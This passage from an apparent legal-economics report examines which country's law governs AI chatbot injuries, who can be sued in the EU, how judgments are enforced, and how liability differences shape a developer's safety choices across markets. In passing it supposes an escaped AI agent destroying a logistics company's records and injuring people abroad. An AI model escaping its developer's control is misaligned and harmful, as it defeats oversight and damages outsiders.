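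Spain is one of seven EU countries in which an older treaty can take priority over Rome II. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental body, drafted this treaty, the *Convention of 2 October 1973 on the Law Applicable to Products Liability*. It does not apply between a victim and the company that gave them the right to use the product, so Rome II governs the woman's claim against the developer. If she had been driving during the seizure and had hit a cyclist, the cyclist's claim against the developer might come under the treaty, though Fossati considers it uncertain whether the treaty covers software. Rome II and the treaty would give the same result, since the treaty applies the law of the place of injury when the victim also lives there.

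Spanish law therefore governs the woman's claim, including the presumptions, the burden of proof and the level of compensation, even if she sues the subsidiary in Ireland. But Spain may be late in implementing the new product liability directive, in which case its law would follow the 1985 rules until it does.

Britain kept Rome II (*Regulation (EC) No 864/2007*, 2007) after leaving the EU, with the wording of Articles 4 and 5 unchanged. So English law would normally govern a claim by an English user injured at home by the same chatbot.

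The rule also limits how far strict liability laws protect people abroad. If a French company's chatbot injures a Houston resident, a French court would normally apply Texas law, and the directive would not help the victim. Strict liability in France therefore gives a French developer a reason to protect French users but no direct reason to protect Texans. When a lawsuit combines claims from several countries, several laws can apply. The Commission points out that in a group action the court must determine where each victim's damage occurred, which makes the case slower and more expensive.

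### Defendants inside the EU

The woman may prefer to sue somebody in Europe. Under Article 8 of the European Union's Directive 2024/2853, a manufacturer outside the EU remains liable, and the product's importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are liable too. If there is no importer or representative in the EU, the claimant can turn to a fulfilment service provider, such as a company that stores and dispatches goods for foreign sellers. The directive's text makes both the importer and the representative liable, although Conventus Law describes the representative as liable only when there is no importer.

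These categories fit physical goods such as toasters better than a chatbot on an American server. The directive defines an importer as any person who places a product from outside the EU on the EU market, and does not require that person to be in the EU. An Irish subsidiary that supplies the chatbot to Europeans is therefore probably an importer. Without a subsidiary, a Californian company that sells directly may be its own importer, in which case the woman has no additional defendant. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, defines importers more narrowly. cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* shows that an importer under that law must be established in the EU.

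A company that rents out servers does not fit the definition of a fulfilment service provider well either. The definition requires at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, and such a company does none of these in the ordinary sense.

The authorised representative is a more promising defendant. The EU's AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose AI models to appoint one, though many open-source models are exempt. A representative under the AI Act probably counts under the EU directive, because the directive's preamble refers to representatives appointed for specified tasks under EU legislation and mentions product safety law only as an example. The developer could object that the appointment concerns the model and not the chatbot built on it, but Article 8 of the directive also covers foreign manufacturers of components. The representative may not have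 the money to pay.

If the woman downloaded the chatbot from an app store, she could ask the store to name a responsible company in the EU. The store becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month, unless it can name the distributor that supplied the app. A store that merely connects traders and buyers is liable only if it also presented the app in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the store provided it or controlled whoever did. Most stores display the developer's name, so few are likely to be liable.

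She is in a much stronger position if she got the chatbot through a Spanish business. A health insurer that offers the chatbot under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, and she can claim the full amount from it. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the developer in San Francisco.

### Collecting the money

A Spanish judgment against an Irish subsidiary is enforceable in Ireland without a new lawsuit, so the woman should be paid unless the group keeps too few assets in the subsidiary. If the only defendant is the Californian parent and it has no assets in Europe, she must ask an American court to recognise the judgment.

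No treaty obliges a US court to enforce a foreign money judgment, as Legal 500's *Enforcement of Judgments in Civil and Commercial Matters* confirmed in May 2026. State law governs enforcement. Letters Blogatory's *The United States Signs the Judgments Convention* (2022) describes Americans as enforcing foreign money judgments "quite liberally", more so than other countries enforce American ones. California and most other states have adopted versions of a uniform act, under which courts recognise a final foreign money judgment unless a listed objection applies, such as fraud, lack of notice, an unfair court system, or the foreign court's lack of proper authority over the defendant.

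American judges asked to enforce a foreign judgment apply broadly their own standards when deciding whether the foreign court had jurisdiction. A developer that sold subscriptions in Spain would struggle to argue that a Spanish court lacked jurisdiction, even if it had stayed away from the trial. A developer that had never dealt with Spain would have a good argument. Enforcement also costs money, so a lawyer might pursue a €200,000 award across the Atlantic, but not the few hundred euros that a family could claim for lost photographs.

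The main attempt at a worldwide system is the HCCH's *Convention of 2 July 2019* (2019), often called the Hague Judgments Convention. It is in force for the EU except Denmark, the UK, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. The United States signed it in March 2022 but has not ratified it. In a comment on EAPIL's *The US Signs the Hague Judgments Conventions* (2022), Louise Ellen Teitz pointed out that the United States had signed a related convention in 2009 but never ratified it, largely because there was no agreement on how to divide its implementation between federal and state law.

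Even between member countries, the convention helps less with injury claims than its wide coverage suggests. HSF Kramer's *Hague 2019 judgments convention comes into force in UK* (2025) notes that the convention covers consumer contracts. But for injury claims outside contract, the main route requires the act or omission that directly caused the harm to have taken place in the country whose court gave the judgment. That route also covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, so it is a poor fit for claims over depression or deleted files.

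Suppose the developer is in London and has no office or assets in the EU. The woman wins in Seville and takes her judgment to England. She could argue that the harmful act was the answer that appeared on her phone in Spain, but the company would reply that it designed the chatbot in London. If she loses that argument, she must rely on older English case law, which generally requires the defendant to have been present in Spain or to have accepted the Spanish court's authority. Her judgment might therefore be harder to enforce in London than in San Francisco, even though the UK has joined the convention and the United States has not. She could avoid some of these difficulties by claiming for breach of contract, or by suing in England from the start and asking the court to apply Spanish law.

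### Suing in California instead

The woman might prefer to sue in California anyway, for its juries and larger awards. An American court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the defendant. A state's courts have this for any claim against a company that is incorporated or has its main place of business there, so a Californian court has it over a company based in San Francisco. Courts in other states normally need a link between the claim and the company's activities in their state.

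The court can still decline the case under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, which lets a judge halt or dismiss a lawsuit that belongs in another country. In 1991 California's supreme court upheld an order halting claims by Norwegian and Swedish families whose relatives had died after receiving allegedly defective heart valves. A Californian company had designed and made the valves, but the court held that Scandinavia was a suitable place to try the cases. It gave no weight to the argument that Scandinavian law was less favourable to the families. A federal court used the same doctrine to send the claims over the Bhopal gas disaster to India.

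Judges usually make the company accept the foreign court's authority as a condition of halting the case, which removes one objection if the claimant later returns to enforce that court's judgment. AI claimants have a further argument for keeping the case where they filed it, because most of the evidence about how a chatbot works comes from the developer's files and engineers. The lawsuits that the Canadian mother and the Chinese parents have filed against OpenAI in California may show how much weight judges give that argument.

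If the case stays in California, the judge must choose which law to apply, and American states do this differently. Many apply the law of the state or country with the most significant relationship to the case, which for a personal injury is usually the place of injury. A few always apply the law of the place of injury. California courts apply the law of the government whose interests would suffer more if its law were not applied. In 2010 the California Supreme Court applied Oklahoma law, which barred the claim, to a man who had been exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma and later moved to California. The woman could therefore sue in California and still have her claim decided under Spanish law, though she would keep the jury and American procedure.

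### What the terms of use can change

Developers' terms of use often specify which law applies and which court or arbitrator will hear disputes. Under Article 14 of Rome II, the parties to an injury claim can choose the law after the harm has happened. They can choose it beforehand only if all of them are engaged in commercial activity and have freely negotiated the agreement. A clause choosing Californian law therefore does not apply to the woman's injury claim. It may not apply to a claim by a small business that clicked "accept" either, since there was no negotiation. The developer could argue instead that its contract with the woman shows a manifestly closer connection with California, but a court is unlikely to let a standard form get around Article 14.

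Arbitration sends a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court. American courts generally enforce arbitration clauses against consumers, even when the clause also bans group claims, so for American users this may be the most effective clause in the contract. EU law allows courts to strike out unfair terms. In 2006 the Court of Justice held that a Spanish court must annul an arbitration award against a mobile phone customer if the arbitration clause was unfair, even though she had not objected during the arbitration.

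A clause that fails in Spain can still affect whether a California court recognises the Spanish judgment. The state's version of the uniform act allows a judge to refuse recognition when the foreign lawsuit broke an agreement to settle the dispute another way. The woman's lawyers would have to persuade the judge that the agreement was invalid.

The terms normally don't bind people who never accepted them, such as the cyclist. Children can often cancel contracts they made, and courts disagree on when a dead user's family must arbitrate.

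### Copied models and people who are not customers

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that cross-border harm is inherent in the way companies build and supply AI, and that national liability rules are increasingly inadequate for it. Tran's smallest example is an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. A European in his position could not rely on Rome II, which excludes defamation and privacy, so each country's own rules would determine which law applies. American courts also refuse to enforce foreign defamation judgments that give speech less protection than American law does.

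Tran's next example is a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. Tran considers the local company's liability relatively clear but the foreign developer's unsettled. The EU directive resolves part of this question. If a company in Madrid built the chatbot on a model that an American developer had released commercially, both could be liable. The developer could try to prove that the defect came from the Madrid company's design, but it could hardly claim that it didn't expect people in Spain to use a model that anyone could download. Publishing a model for commercial reasons therefore removes much of the protection a developer would get from keeping its own chatbot out of Spain.

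If thieves copy an unreleased model, the developer has a strong defence to a product liability claim because it never placed the model on the market. Victims would have to argue that the developer guarded the model carelessly. If a court treats that as an ordinary negligence claim, Article 4 of Rome II applies. It has no foreseeability exception, so the law of the country where the damage occurs would govern the claim even if the developer had never thought of doing business there.

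The same rule would help a logistics company in Valencia if an escaped AI agent destroyed its records. Whether it would help with lost bookings is less certain, since the Commission reports continuing disputes over where a purely financial loss occurs. Collecting damages would be the larger problem. A Californian judge may well refuse to enforce a Spanish judgment against a developer that lost control of a test and had no customers in Spain, because the developer had too little connection to Spain for its courts to hear the case. The company would therefore do better to sue in California.

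For catastrophes that would overwhelm any single country's courts and funds, Tran also looks to pooled compensation schemes like those used for nuclear accidents. Choice-of-law rules can't help much in those cases, because no developer could pay the damages. Tran seems too pessimistic about ordinary injuries to users in Europe, where the victim can usually sue in a local court under local law.

### Moving, leaving and keeping no assets

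If the San Francisco company moved its headquarters to Singapore but continued to sell in Spain, Spanish law would still apply to the woman's claim, because under Rome II it makes no difference where the company is based or where it trained the model. At most, a Spanish court would take account of the safety rules in force where the engineers worked. American courts sometimes give weight to where a company made its decisions, but a user injured in Texas could normally still sue in a Texas court under Texas law. In 2021 the Supreme Court allowed people to sue Ford in the states where they were injured because Ford did extensive business there, even though it had first sold those cars elsewhere.

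The move does make it harder to collect damages. The woman can no longer easily sue in California or get documents from the company there. She would have to enforce a Spanish judgment in Singapore, whose courts broadly follow the older English approach to foreign judgments. If the company has no subsidiary or property in the EU, it could probably ignore her.

A developer can therefore protect itself by keeping assets out of the strict market, whether or not it moves its headquarters. A developer worried about American juries may gain most, because courts in many countries refuse to enforce punitive damages, which made up most of the Miami jury's award against Tesla. But keeping assets out is harder for a large developer than a small one. Business customers often want a local company to contract with, data centres are hard to hide, and a court may be able to seize subscription payments before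 they leave the country.

A developer gets the fullest protection against users' claims by not selling in Spain at all. This weakens the case for Spanish jurisdiction, gives the developer a realistic chance of relying on the foreseeability exception, and gives a Californian judge a reason to refuse to recognise a Spanish judgment. In return, the developer gives up its Spanish revenue and must avoid publishing the model in a way that lets it reach Spain anyway.

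Moving headquarters does little to protect a developer from claims by its customers in Spain, but it may protect it from claims by people who are not customers. The logistics company in Valencia has no contract with the developer and no subsidiary to sue, and a Spanish judgment may be worthless, so its best chance of payment is to sue where the developer is based. If the developer moves its headquarters and its riskiest tests to a country with slow courts or weak negligence law, outsiders like this company may lose their only practical claim.

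## How differing liability changes a developer's best choice

Once a developer knows which claims it could face, it can spend money to prevent accidents, pay for the ones that happen, or sell less of the product. Economists have a standard way of comparing these options in one market, and adding a few terms extends it to two markets.

### Care and activity

Shavell distinguishes the care a seller takes from its level of activity, meaning how much it sells. Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $100 a year to supply and causes $10 of harm on average. Better testing would add $4 to the cost and cut the harm to $2.

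Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it does the testing. The subscription costs it $110 without the testing and $106 with it, so it tests, and in a competitive market the price settles at $106. Under negligence, if courts expect the testing, a developer that skips it still faces costs of $110. One that tests owes no damages and can charge $104, while victims bear the remaining $2 of harm.

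The developer takes the same care under both rules but sells more under negligence. A customer who values the chatbot at $105 will buy it for $104, even though its full cost, including the harm, is $106. This happens when the victims are strangers, such as a cyclist hit by a driver having a seizure, or when subscribers bear the harm themselves but underestimate the risk. Subscribers who bear the harm and understand the risk would add the $2 to the price and decide not to buy. Shavell shows that courts could partly correct for the extra sales by demanding more care than would otherwise be worth its cost, which would raise the price and reduce sales.

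Competition for customers is a weak substitute for liability when people can't tell which sellers are safer. In Shavell's example, diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but not which kitchens are clean. A restaurant that improved its hygiene would have higher costs but could not charge more, so no restaurant does this. Chatbot users are probably in a similar position, since few could say which developer's medical answers are safest.

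Lawyers disagree about how well the distinction between care and activity fits AI. If Weil is right that courts look at carelessness narrowly, only strict liability would cover the decision to build a dangerous system. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that releasing a dangerous AI model can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 ruling by Pennsylvania's supreme court that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. That precedent would help the victims of an AI model that nobody should have released, but it would do little to limit how many people a developer serves, because no court is likely to find a developer careless for serving 90 million people instead of 60 million.

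### A developer selling in two markets

Now suppose the developer sells in a strict market, S, and a lenient one, L, and is considering one safety measure. High care means using the measure and low care means leaving it out. The values below are invented. All except the percentages are in millions of dollars over the life of the product.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| R_S, R_L | Revenue in each market, net of ordinary costs | 100, 150 |
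| F | One-off cost of developing the measure | 20 |
| v_S, v_L | Cost of running the measure in each market | 10, 10 |
| K | Extra cost of keeping two versions | 5 |
| p_low | Chance of an accident in a market with low care | 5% |
| p_high | Chance of an accident in a market with high care | 1% |
| λ_S, λ_L | Expected payment per accident | 1,000, 200 |

The expected payment λ already allows for victims who never sue and claims that fail, so p multiplied by λ is the developer's expected liability in a market. If the developer uses the measure in both markets, its profit is:

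R_S + R_L − F − v_S − v_L − p_high λ_S − p_high λ_L

If it uses the measure only in S, its profit is:

R_S + R_L − F − v_S − K − p_high λ_S − p_low λ_L

Most of the terms are the same in both lines and cancel. Given that the developer uses the measure in S, it therefore also uses it in L when:

**v_L < K + (p_low − p_high) λ_L**

For users in L to get the measure, running it there has to cost less than keeping two versions plus the extra damages that the less safe version would bring. F drops out because the developer has already spent it for S. λ_S also drops out, so liability in the strict market can determine whether the measure exists, but not whether users in the lenient market then get it. If K is larger than v_L, they get it even if L has no liability.

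Siegmann and Anderljung give reasons why v and K could each be high or low. Software usually costs a lot to develop and little to copy, which suggests a low v. But v is higher for measures that need staff, such as content moderation, because a company needs more moderators as it gains users. One 2021 estimate put Facebook's total at between 15,000 and 35,000. K depends on how early in development the versions must diverge. Retraining an AI model on different data means paying for much of the work twice, while leaving out an on-screen notice is cheap. K also includes the cost of working out which country each user is in, which Siegmann and Anderljung expect to be low.

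In the example, the right-hand side of the condition is 5 + 0.04 × 200 = 13. Running the measure in L costs 10, so the developer uses it there too.

| Choice | Profit | Accident chance in S | Accident chance in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| High care everywhere | 198 | 1% | 1% |
| Two versions, high care only in S | 195 | 1% | 5% |
| Low care everywhere | 190 | 5% | 5% |
| Sell only in L, with low care | 140 | none from this product | 5% |

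The profit of 198 is 250 in revenue, less 40 for developing and running the measure and 12 in expected damages. If keeping two versions cost 1 instead of 5, that choice would earn 199 and become the best one. Users in L would then face five times the risk because engineering costs fell, even though neither country's law had changed.

Raising λ_S while holding everything else fixed first lowers the accident chance in the lenient market from 5% to 1%, then raises it back to 5%. When λ_S is below 800, the developer uses low care in both markets because the measure costs more than it saves. Between 800 and 6,800, it uses high care in both. Above 6,800, it leaves S and also drops the measure in L, where developing and running it would cost 30 and save only 8 in damages.

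A developer that already has the measure when S tightens its rules stays in S longer, until λ_S reaches 8,800, because leaving would not recover the 20 it spent on the measure. It would also stay longer if it could raise its prices in S, which Siegmann and Anderljung think is possible for AI products with few substitutes.

### Negligence and firms that cannot pay

These results assume that both markets use strict liability and that S has larger payments. If S used negligence instead, and its courts accepted the measure as reasonable care, a developer that used the measure would owe nothing there after an accident. High care everywhere would earn 208 however large the awards were, so large awards wouldn't give a careful developer a reason to leave S, although they can under strict liability.

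In L, negligence could give the developer a stronger or weaker incentive to use the measure than strict liability with the same awards. If courts there consider the measure part of reasonable care, using it saves the developer the whole 10 it would otherwise expect to pay, compared with 8 under strict liability. If they don't, using it saves nothing.

A liability rule's formal label doesn't determine which case applies. American "strict" product liability, for example, has moved towards negligence for defects in design and warnings, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains. Where plaintiffs must show a reasonable alternative design, selling two versions could raise λ_L, because a plaintiff in L could point to the safer version sold in S.

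The answer changes if the developer is judgment-proof. Suppose it can pay at most 300 per accident. It then earns 225 by taking low care everywhere and 205 by taking high care everywhere, even though victims in S suffer as much as before.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability for such firms. He imagines a developer with less than a trillion dollars in assets that can release an AI model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the damage would be a trillion dollars in one case and five trillion in the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the firm, so it has no reason to prefer the smaller one. Under negligence, it might owe nothing if it took more care. In the two-market example, using negligence in S makes only some firms more careful. The developer adopts the measure if it has more than 640 to lose, compared with 800 under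 strict liability. A firm with 300 to lose takes low care under either rule.

### When developers can't predict the standard

A negligence rule is clear only if the developer knows in advance what a court will expect. Calfee and Craswell (1985) found that uncertainty about the legal standard can lead to too little care or too much. Their paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, is an early version of Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

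Let H be the expected harm and q the chance that a court would hold the developer liable. Both rise as the developer takes more risk, at rates H′ and q′. Starting from the level of risk that is best for society, the developer gains by taking slightly more risk if:

(1 − q)H′ > q′H

A developer takes too little care if the part of the extra harm it expects not to pay for outweighs the increased chance of having to pay for all of the harm, including accidents that a careful developer would also have caused. It takes too much care if the increased chance of paying outweighs the unpaid part.

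In the two-market example, the measure prevents harm worth 8 in L. Suppose courts in L find the developer negligent after half of all accidents, whether or not it used the measure. Using the measure then saves the developer only 4 in damages, so the right-hand side of the main condition falls from 13 to 9 and the developer switches to two versions. Now suppose courts find the developer negligent after nine in ten accidents if it didn't use the measure, and after one in ten if it did. Using the measure then saves 8.8 in damages, more than the 8 in harm it prevents, so a developer might pay 8.5 for it.

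Calfee and Craswell show that developers may take too much care even when courts are as likely to be too lenient as too harsh. They also show that this excess disappears if a careless defendant pays only for the harm its carelessness added. In accident cases, courts often can't separate that harm from the harm a careful defendant would also have caused, so they award the full loss.

Unpredictable American juries make developers more careful if careful developers fare noticeably better in court than careless ones, and less careful if verdicts seem random. Uncertainty can also make a market less attractive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) concludes that uncertainty leaves businesses worse off when worse violations are more likely to lead to enforcement. That probably describes American injury claims, since lawyers who work for a share of the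 award have reason to choose cases involving the worst conduct.

### Lost sales, regulation and accidents that cross borders

Damages are only part of what an accident costs a developer. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that the fear of losing customers and the need to meet safety regulations often give firms enough reason to make products safe, so liability adds little. Liability is also expensive, since getting a dollar to a victim costs more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. They accept that liability may be worth having where market pressure and regulation are weak, as both seem to be for AI accidents that injure third parties.

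Where accidents do cost the developer sales, the loss adds to λ. If each accident in L costs it more than 25 in sales on top of the 200 in damages, high care everywhere is again the best choice, even when keeping two versions costs only 1. The sales could be lost in S, because customers there read about the accident too. Ramakrishnan cites studies in which the harm a lawsuit did to companies' reputations deterred them more than the money they had to pay.

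Injuries can also cross borders. If one in ten accidents caused by the L version also injures somebody in S, where the expected payment is 1,000, λ_L effectively rises from 200 to 300. An escaped AI agent might injure people abroad more often than that. Bad medical advice would mostly harm people in the country where they received it.

Some precautions also make claims easier to prove, which raises λ and gives the developer a reason not to take those precautions. Ramakrishnan compares publishing an AI model for anyone to download with running it on the developer's own computers. If attackers use a downloaded copy, their victims will struggle to show which AI model was involved, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own computers can keep records. Strict liability therefore gives the developer a reason to publish the model, which is the riskier option. Negligence does too, but under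 negligence the developer might also have to defend that choice in court.

If regulation in L requires the measure, the developer must use it there whatever λ_L is. If only S requires it, a developer that stays in S must spend F and v_S regardless of liability, but the condition for using the measure in L does not change.

Liability can also influence a developer through its business customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a company that supplies one AI model to several competing firms and is not liable for accidents. The firms bear the cost of accidents, so they are willing to pay the supplier for more safety training. A hospital in S might pay for a safer AI model, and if the supplier gives every customer the same model, patients in L would benefit too.

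### Competitors who don't follow

If the measure makes the chatbot refuse more questions, some users in L will switch to a rival that still answers them. This lost revenue counts as part of v_L. In the original example, two versions become the better choice if the developer loses more than 3 of the 150 it earns in L. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals.

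Rivals may also act together. Siegmann and Anderljung expect this to be easier in an industry with a few large firms. They note that Google, Facebook and other large technology companies applied an EU hate speech code of conduct worldwide.

Researchers disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster would restrain rival developers if there were no liability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) considers two developers racing for a technology that would give the winner nearly everything. A catastrophe would hurt both, whoever caused it, so neither can protect itself by waiting, and the size of the catastrophe does not affect when they deploy.

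Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low, the leader holds back when it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. The results differ largely because the runner-up gets almost nothing in Tan's model, while a firm that falls behind in theirs still earns money and can catch up. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a product.

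Both analyses suggest that liability could discourage early deployment. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would hold back more readily if they had to bear some of society's losses. Tan calculates that private liability equal to the two developers' combined loss would remove the incentive to deploy too early. He accepts that nobody could collect after an existential disaster but argues that the threat of liability would still deter developers, because the same failures can cause smaller accidents. That is plausible for accidents a firm could survive. For larger ones, increasing the liability adds no deterrence, because a developer with 300 to lose would lose all of it whether the claim was for 3,000 or 300,000. Tan's remedy also applies to both rivals. If strict rules cover only one of them, that developer has a reason to slow down, but the other may deploy first.

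### Measuring the terms

Developers know most of these quantities better than anyone else. Company accounts often show revenue by region, though rarely for a single product. The costs F and v appear in engineering budgets, computing bills and staff numbers, which outsiders usually see only if a lawsuit or investigation reveals them.

Siegmann and Anderljung report that the European Commission expected the EU's draft AI Act to add 6 to 10% to investment in developing high-risk systems. A study done for the Commission put the figure as high as 17% of development costs. These figures don't show whether a developer would use a measure in L, because that depends on the running cost there, which the estimates don't separate from one-off costs.

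The best clue to what it would cost a developer to keep separate versions for different countries is whether it already does so for other reasons. If it does, adding one more difference is probably cheap. The number of staff who maintain the versions and any delays to releases in one country would measure this cost more directly.

To estimate p, researchers can test the same AI model with and without the measure and count dangerous answers. They then need medical records or incident reports to learn how many of those answers lead to injuries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence on how well leading developers' safety measures work over the long term.

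Verdicts and settlements provide evidence on λ, but many settlements are confidential, and results from one place may not apply in another. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), the mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues, cites Best and Donohue's finding that juries were less likely to put more than half the blame on a victim in states where doing so would deny the victim any payment. A lawyer who applied one state's verdicts to another state's rules would therefore misjudge what a developer would pay.

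Insurance premiums may be more useful. A premium depends on both p and λ, but p is about the same in both markets if a developer sells an identical product in each and people use it in the same way. In that case, the ratio of the premiums per user is a rough estimate of λ_S/λ_L.

The most direct test of the whole argument would be whether a developer changes its product in L after S alone tightens its liability rules. The EU's new product liability directive is an opportunity to check, but the AI Act imposes safety duties on some of the same companies, so a change could be a response to either law. Comparing Finland with Germany would avoid that problem, because the AI Act applies in both, while Finland's draft law drops the development-risk defence that Germany keeps. But a developer is unlikely to build a separate version for a market as small as Finland, so finding no difference between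 the two countries would be weak evidence about how it treats larger markets.

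## Past cases in which strict rules in one place raised standards elsewhere

Companies in several older industries have sold the same product under strict rules in one place and lenient rules in another. In some of these cases, standards rose in both places, but the strict rule usually came from a regulator. Fewer cases show what happens when the pressure on companies comes from the risk of having to pay damages.

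### California's cars and the Brussels effect

California has set its own limits on car exhaust since the 1960s, and federal law allows it to be stricter than the rest of the United States. The political scientist David Vogel named the spread of such rules the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. He gave a political explanation, in which companies that already had to meet a strict standard in one place lobbied for similar rules in others. German carmakers, for instance, already sold cars with catalytic converters in the United States, and they supported tighter European limits that French and Italian rivals opposed. In the popular version of the story, carmakers built every car to California's standard because making a separate version for everywhere else was too expensive, but Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, points out that Vogel did not claim this.

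In the popular version of the "California effect", drivers in Texas get cleaner cars without any change in the law there, whereas in Vogel's version a legislature has to act first. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* offers some evidence for Vogel's version, finding that developing countries that export cars to places with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards at home. The effect doesn't seem to extend to pollution control in general. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at what American states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994 and found that California's example had a minor influence at best.

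Bradford's Brussels effect covers both routes, but in its best-known form companies change their products voluntarily. Frankenreiter summarises Bradford's five conditions for it: a large market, the regulatory capacity to make and enforce rules, stringent standards, inelastic targets (the people or things a rule covers can't easily move out of its reach), and nondivisibility (a company can't cheaply apply the standard in one country alone). Bradford had regulators in mind, and damages awarded by courts meet each condition differently.

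A regulator in a large market has power because it can keep out a product that breaks the rules, and the company then loses all its revenue there. Under liability rules, the company loses only part of that revenue in damages. Market size still matters, since more users bring more claims and make it easier to recover the one-off cost of a safety measure. But a company that dislikes the measure can keep selling without it and pay the damages.

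Regulatory capacity means expert agencies, which the EU has built deliberately. The equivalent for liability is people willing to sue, lawyers who can afford to take their cases, and courts that can make a company hand over its files. The United States has more of this than the EU, so if liability has its own version of the Brussels effect, it may well start in American courts.

Demanding liability rules are also harder to spread to other places than demanding regulations. An emission limit gives engineers a target and a test for meeting it, whereas a verdict sets the damages for one accident. Two developers could read the same verdict and take different precautions, or conclude that the jury was unusual and do nothing. Regulators also announce when a rule will take effect, but the first large verdict may come years after the product went on sale.

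The fourth condition holds for liability to users, but less well for the assets needed to pay damages. According to an article in the Revue Européenne du Droit, consumers stay where they are, so companies have to follow the rules of the market they sell in, whereas capital can leave. Liability to users is also tied to their location, because courts usually apply the law of the place where the injury happened. But a victim who wants to collect damages needs the company's assets, which are capital and can be moved elsewhere.

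Nondivisibility, the difficulty of making different versions of a product for different markets, depends mostly on the product. Under both regulation and liability, leaving a warning off a label is easy and redesigning an engine twice is expensive. But a regulator forces the company to make the safer version for the strict market, so the company only has to decide whether to sell that version elsewhere too. Under liability, it might never make the safer version.

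Vogel's political route, in which companies that already meet a strict standard support its adoption elsewhere, also works less well for strict liability. A carmaker that already meets an emission limit loses little when another country adopts it, and its rivals may lose a lot. If another country adopted strict liability, even a careful AI developer would have to pay for the accidents it failed to prevent there. It would have more reason to support a negligence standard that it already met.

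### Measuring the spread of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, provides the best measurements of how a strict rule affects digital businesses elsewhere. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and covers businesses in the EU and foreign ones that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR generally doesn't apply when an American website deals with a visitor in Ohio, so any privacy that visitor gains from it is a spillover.

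Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. A news page usually contacts outside companies when someone opens it, to load advertisements, count visitors or show videos. These contacts can reveal personal data, especially if the company leaves a cookie, a small file that lets it recognise the same browser later. The researchers counted the outside domains that each site contacted and grouped the sites by where their owners and audiences were. They then estimated how far these counts dropped immediately after the GDPR took effect, allowing for earlier trends.

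| Site's owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains | Change in those leaving cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside | Outside | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The spillover, shown in the last row, is less than a third of the change at EU sites with EU audiences, and it did not last. By November 2018, sites not covered by the law were contacting more outside domains than before it took effect. Their use of cookies had returned to its earlier level by October. Cookie use then fell again at all four groups of sites, at about the time two web browsers started blocking such cookies.

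Peukert and colleagues are cautious about attributing the changes to the GDPR, because it reached so widely that they had no obviously unaffected sites for comparison. As a check, they looked at piracy sites, whose owners were unlikely to worry about privacy law, and found no significant change. Some owners in the last row may simply have feared that the law applied to them, since in 2018 it was unclear when a foreign site counted as targeting Europeans.

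One of their explanations is liability. Under the GDPR, a website can be jointly responsible for what its outside suppliers do with personal data, and users can sue it for damages. A site that could not judge a supplier's practices could reduce its legal risk by dropping the supplier. That may help explain the fall at sites the law covered, but a site that was certain the GDPR didn't apply had no such liability to avoid.

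A second group of studies examined what companies promise in their privacy policies. *Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) compared the policies that firms showed to American and European visitors, and found that 75% of firms used the same one for both. According to *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with the two researchers, their sample had 177 firms, and American policies were more likely to include protections that were cheap to provide. The strongest predictor of a spillover to American policies was a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that in-house lawyers talk to one another, and that American staff take the GDPR more seriously when European colleagues tell them it is important.

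Frankenreiter reached a much more sceptical conclusion. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites, usually once a week, from November 2017 to October 2019. Popular American sites run by companies outside the EU made up 357 of these, and the rest were European sites or European versions of foreign ones. He had both an American and a European policy for 67 services, and about half of these services added noticeably more new text to the European one when the GDPR took effect.

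He also drew on a sample of 150 American sites whose privacy policies were scored by hand on nine GDPR requirements, such as the right to have personal data erased. In October 2018 the average policy met 2.98 of the nine for European customers and 1.23 for American ones. Only 10 sites met more than half of the requirements for Americans, compared with 52 for Europeans. There was some spillover, as 44 sites had improved their treatment of Americans since April, but 10 had made it worse.

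### Why the studies disagree

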